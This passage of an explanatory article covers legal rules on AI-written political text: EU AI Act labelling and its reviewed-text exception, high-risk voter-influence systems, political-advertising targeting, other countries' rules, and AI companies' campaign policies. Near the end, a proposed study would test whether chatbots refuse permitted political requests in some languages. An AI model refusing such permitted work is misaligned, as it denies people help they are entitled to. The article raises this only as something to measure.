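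Smith proposes banning prepared speeches altogether. This would protect honest speakers from suspicion, since nobody suspects that a chatbot wrote a reply to an unexpected interruption. Readers of manifestos and letters have no similar way to tell who wrote them. A politician who wants credit for writing one can keep the drafts as evidence, but few voters will ask to see them.

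## Which rules apply to machine-written political text?

In the European Union, a party can publish a manifesto drafted by a language model without disclosing this if people have properly checked the text and the party takes responsibility for it. The rules are stricter when the party sends different parts of the manifesto to different voters, mainly because this uses personal data. Rules elsewhere mostly concern fake images and voices, and have little effect on text.

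Suppose a tenants' party in an EU country has a language model draft its manifesto, and its staff revise the draft. The party publishes it on its website, then emails renters a passage on rent caps and homeowners a passage on insulation grants.

### The duty to label text

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Under its Article 50, anyone who uses AI professionally to generate or alter text must disclose this if they publish the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. In its guidelines on this article, the European Commission (2026) treats text as published if a fairly large, open-ended group of unrelated people can read it. Politics and democratic processes are among the matters of public interest, and informing the public includes communicating opinions. The disclosure rule therefore covers a manifesto even though it is one-sided, but may not cover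 a short slogan.

Readers must be able to see the label without a special tool by the time they first see the text. A line in a website's terms of use isn't enough.

The party needs no label if it meets two conditions. First, the text must go through human review or editorial control, which means that people with relevant knowledge, or a responsible editor with the power to change or reject it, examine its substance and check its facts. A spelling check or a quick approval by someone who hasn't engaged with the content doesn't count. Second, a person or organisation must hold legal responsibility for the publication and be easy to identify and contact.

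The tenants' party would probably meet both conditions if its housing expert checked the rent figures and its executive reviewed the draft before approving it. A vote at a party congress would be weaker evidence of review, because delegates who approve 150 pages in an afternoon may not have read any of them closely.

The exception no longer applies if a model makes substantive changes after the review. The original review still covers the passage on rent caps if staff copy it word for word into an email, but if a model rewrites it for students, someone has to review the new version or the party has to label it.

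Translations also need a review. Checking makes up nearly all the cost of producing a machine-written manifesto in many languages, while a label costs almost nothing, so a party with little money has a good reason to add the label and skip the checks.

It is less clear whether a label is needed when a model writes a different email for every voter. The guidelines don't count private correspondence as published, or a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it. A party could argue that an email with one reader isn't published either, but a regulator could reply that 50,000 emails making the same promises are one publication. If the party's argument succeeded, the most closely tailored messages would need no label.

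### What has applied since August 2026

The duty to label text took effect on 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* confirms. An amending law that postponed some other parts of the AI Act had come into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

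| Rule | Who has to comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Label unreviewed text on matters of public interest | whoever uses AI to produce the text | 2 August 2026 |
| Make sure people know they are talking to an AI | the chatbot's provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Put machine-readable marks in generated content | the AI system's provider | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
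| Meet the high-risk rules for systems meant to influence votes | mainly the system's provider | 2 December 2027 |

A text published before 2 August needs no label. If a party published it in September, it needs one even if a model wrote it in July, unless it meets the two conditions for the exception. This legal duty did not depend on the guidelines, which become applicable only after formal adoption, once every language version is ready, according to a communication by the European Commission (2026).

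The Swedish motions and British ministers' statements in Suvanto and colleagues' study all date from before August, and Britain isn't in the EU, so their lack of disclosure didn't breach this rule. Suvanto told Chalmers that the AI Act is rather vague and exempts people who only use AI for editing, Delaryd reports. She thinks Swedish politicians may still reconsider what they disclose because they want voters' trust. A member who carefully checks a generated motion before submitting it could probably rely on the exception for reviewed text.

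National authorities enforce the duty, and anyone can complain to them. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two applies. Parties can also sign a voluntary code of practice on labelling. Those that don't sign must show that they comply in some other way, and may face more requests for information.

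### Systems meant to influence votes

The AI Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, which companies can sell in the EU only after a risk assessment. One category covers systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. It excludes systems whose output voters don't see directly, such as software that schedules rallies.

In its draft guidelines on this category, the European Commission (2026) counts the decision whether to vote as part of voting behaviour. It classifies systems by their intended purpose, so a persuasion chatbot is high-risk even if it persuades nobody. The table is based on examples in the Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*.

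| What the system does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Drafts slogans and messages that a party reviews and delivers | no |
| Suggests better wording for campaign texts that people wrote | possibly exempt |
| Decides which voters see which political advertisement | yes |
| Chats with voters to win support for a candidate or policy | yes |
| Recommends a party after asking about a voter's views | yes |
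| Gives neutral information on when and where to vote | no |

The tool that drafted the tenants' party's manifesto is therefore not high-risk, but software that used AI to select who gets the passage on rents probably would be. A system that both wrote the emails and sent them without staff seeing them would probably also be high-risk, because the exclusion for drafting tools covers only those that don't distribute the text.

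This distinction fits the evidence on persuasion fairly well, since conversations with chatbots changed opinions more than single messages did. But it depends on what the provider intends. In *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), a network of democracy organisations, welcomes the draft's examples but finds gaps. Software that analyses voter data can escape the category by only "informing" a campaign, even if the campaign then uses the analysis to target voters. EPD wants the rules to cover such software whenever its results feed directly into messages to voters.

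The draft exempts general-purpose chatbots if they have sufficient safeguards, such as declining to give voting advice. EPD infers that a chatbot without such safeguards could count as a voting advice tool, but complains that this is hard to find in the text. This point may matter more than any of the examples, because far more people use general chatbots than party ones. EPD expects the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

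### Which extracts count as political advertising?

A separate EU regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025, covers both human-written and machine-written text. According to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, political advertisements must carry a clear label and show who paid for them, what they cost and, where relevant, which audience they target.

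The legal definition of political advertising covers almost any message from a party, even one that staff prepare and post themselves, unless it is purely private or commercial. It therefore includes the manifesto on the party's website. But the European Commission says in draft guidance from 2025 that the labelling rules don't apply when nobody provides a publishing service, as when a party posts on its own social media account. Liberties (2025), a civil liberties organisation, called the draft's wording on such in-house activities unclear.

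Article 18 sets separate rules for targeting. A party may use personal data to choose who gets an online political advertisement only if it collected the data from those people and they explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. The party can't profile people using sensitive data, such as their political opinions. Newsletters to members and subscribers are exempt unless the party uses personal data to decide who gets which message.

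| How the passage on rents reaches voters | Advertising label | Targeting rules |
|---|---|---|
| Staff post it on the party's own social media page | no | no |
| The party pays a newspaper to print it | yes | no |
| The party pays a website to show it to selected renters | yes | yes |
| Staff email the same newsletter to every subscriber | no | no |
| Staff email it only to people whose data shows that they rent | no | yes |

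The tenants' party's emails are in the last row. They don't need an advertising label, but the party does need the renters' explicit consent. Article 19 also requires a party that targets people this way to tell them whether an AI system helped target the message, but not whether AI wrote it.

Under the European Union's regulation, fines for breaching the labelling rules can reach 6% of annual income or budget, which would be €600,000 for a party with an income of €10 million. Data protection authorities handle breaches of the targeting rules and can impose fines as large as those for serious breaches of data protection law.

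In October 2026 the Commission launched a pilot of a public database of online political advertisements. It should eventually show who paid for each one and whether the sponsor used personal data to target it, which would help journalists compare what a party promises different groups. But it won't include unpaid posts or emails. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertising in the EU in autumn 2025 because of the regulation, so parties have more reason to use channels the database doesn't cover.

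### Brazil, the United States, Britain and Argentina

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court adopted rules on AI for the 2024 local elections. Campaigns had to label images and sounds they created or altered with AI, and couldn't use a deepfake of anyone to help or harm a candidate, even with that person's permission. A candidate who broke the deepfake ban could lose the right to stand or, if already elected, lose the seat.

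The labelling rule was about images and sound, so it didn't clearly apply to a written manifesto. It did apply to campaign chatbots, which were also banned from pretending to be the candidate. Takahiro Anno's AI avatar in Tokyo would probably have broken that ban, even though everyone knew it was an avatar.

More than half of US states have laws on deceptive AI content in elections. Most of these laws cover images, audio and video that make a real person appear to do or say something they didn't. They don't cover a machine-written leaflet with accurate promises, and in most cases they wouldn't cover a forged programme either, because it has no fake picture or voice.

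Britain has no law that requires parties to label AI-written text. Digital campaign material usually needs an imprint showing who is responsible for it, but the imprint doesn't have to mention AI. UK Parliament's *AI content labelling* (2026), a June motion signed by 31 members of parliament, most of them Liberal Democrats, calls on the government to require labels for AI-generated content on all online platforms, whether or not it is political. Such motions rarely lead to a debate and don't change the law.

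The other British proposal was for a voluntary code. Before the 2024 general election, campaigning organisations asked the parties in a letter to agree guidelines for using AI in campaigns. *Four steps to protect our elections from AI interference*, by the Electoral Reform Society, one of the letter's signatories, shows that the worry then was mainly about artificial video and audio. A voluntary code can cover text more easily than a law can, since parties can change it after each election, but it doesn't bind anyone who refuses to sign.

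Argentina has no specific rules on AI for its 2027 presidential election. Liotti (2026) reports in *El desafío más sigiloso para la próxima elección* that one chamber of Congress has passed an electoral reform that deals mainly with conventional media and leaves out AI. The electoral courts are worried about this and want to agree a code with the digital platforms before the vote. Liotti thinks that voters asking chatbots about candidates, or even whom to vote for, have replaced fake videos as the main problem. A code with social media platforms would do little about that unless the companies that run the chatbots also joined.

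### What the AI companies allow

A company's terms of use can be stricter than the law. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibit using its services for political campaigning and lobbying. On a literal reading, the ban covers the tenants' party's manifesto and emails. It is less clear whether it covers asking for a more emotional draft of a conference speech, as Andy Burnham's aide did.

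Anthropic used to have a similar ban but replaced it in September 2025 with a narrower one on deceptive or disruptive political uses and on targeting voters. Under these rules, the tenants' party could use Claude to draft the manifesto, but probably not to work out which voters should get which passage. EU law draws a similar distinction. Neither company can enforce its rules on a party that runs an open-weight model itself.

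Campaigns don't always follow the written rules. Indonesian campaigns used OpenAI's models in 2024 even though the company banned such use, according to campaign staff. Companies enforce their rules partly by training models to refuse and partly by closing accounts. Both methods could be less effective in languages that the companies' staff and systems understand less well.

No published study seems to have tested whether companies enforce their campaign rules equally across languages. Researchers could send the same requests in, say, English, Polish, Greek and Latvian, and have native speakers judge the answers. With 400 requests per language, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points. The requests should include permitted ones, such as summarising a published manifesto, because refusing every political request in Latvian would also misapply the rules.

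### Should parties have to disclose?

The simplest argument for disclosure is that voters care. Most Americans in Pew's survey said they would like a candidate less after learning that AI had helped with a speech. Voters can reasonably want to know about AI's help even if it doesn't change their vote, and a politician who hides it is relying on them not to find out.

A duty to disclose could also improve the text. Under the EU's rule, a party that doesn't want a label has to get someone competent to check the facts. This might prevent mistakes such as Indonesia's seven-pillar chatbot answer or a translation program getting a leader's name wrong. The label would then serve mainly to encourage review, which works only if parties would rather pay for the review than carry the label.

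It would be hard to prove that a party had broken the rule. Detectors make mistakes, and even a perfect one could only show that a model wrote the text, which is legal without a label if someone reviewed it. The regulator would have to ask for drafts, comments or emails between staff. A short record of who checked each chapter would take little effort to keep and would be much better evidence than a detector score. But a dishonest party could invent such a record, and a small party might review its text honestly and keep no notes.

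Parties might also respond by labelling text that doesn't need it. Suppose that 10 out of 100 leaflets contain unreviewed machine text. If parties label those 10 and 2 others, a labelled leaflet has an 83% chance of containing such text. If cautious parties label those 10 and 50 others, the chance falls to 17%, and voters learn very little from the label. The risk is serious because models are now part of ordinary office software, and a lawyer will usually advise a party to add a label when in doubt.

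Labels also do little against deception. In experiments, labelling policy messages as AI-written didn't make them less persuasive, and someone who forges an opponent's tax programme won't label it. Voters might trust the forgery more because it has no label. A labelling rule would mostly burden honest parties, particularly small ones without the staff to review texts in several languages.

Free speech is a stronger objection to disclosure rules in some countries than in others. The US Supreme Court gives political speech very strong protection. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), it sided with a woman who had handed out anonymous leaflets against a school tax, and struck down a law that required campaign leaflets to name their author. If a state can't make her give her name, it probably can't make her say what software she used.

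In August 2025 a federal judge struck down on free-speech grounds a California law against deceptive AI content in elections. That law targeted harmful fakes, so a rule for all machine-written text, including accurate text, would be even harder to defend. But American courts have often accepted rules that require political advertisers to reveal who paid for their ads. A narrow disclosure rule for parties and candidates might survive for similar reasons, but one that also covered private citizens probably wouldn't.

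Another objection is that parties have never had to disclose their speechwriters, so they shouldn't have to disclose their use of a model. The comparison works for a reviewed manifesto but is weaker for text that nobody has read, because a human speechwriter has at least read the speech and can answer questions about it. The EU's exception makes the same distinction, which is a good reason to prefer it to a rule requiring labels on all AI-assisted text.

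The case for disclosure is strongest for chatbots that talk to voters, since nobody reviews their answers first and voters may think a person is replying. Breaches are also much easier to prove with chatbots, because anyone can start a conversation and see whether the chatbot says what it is. For manifestos, it would be more useful for parties to name the people who checked each language version than to state that a model helped with the draft.
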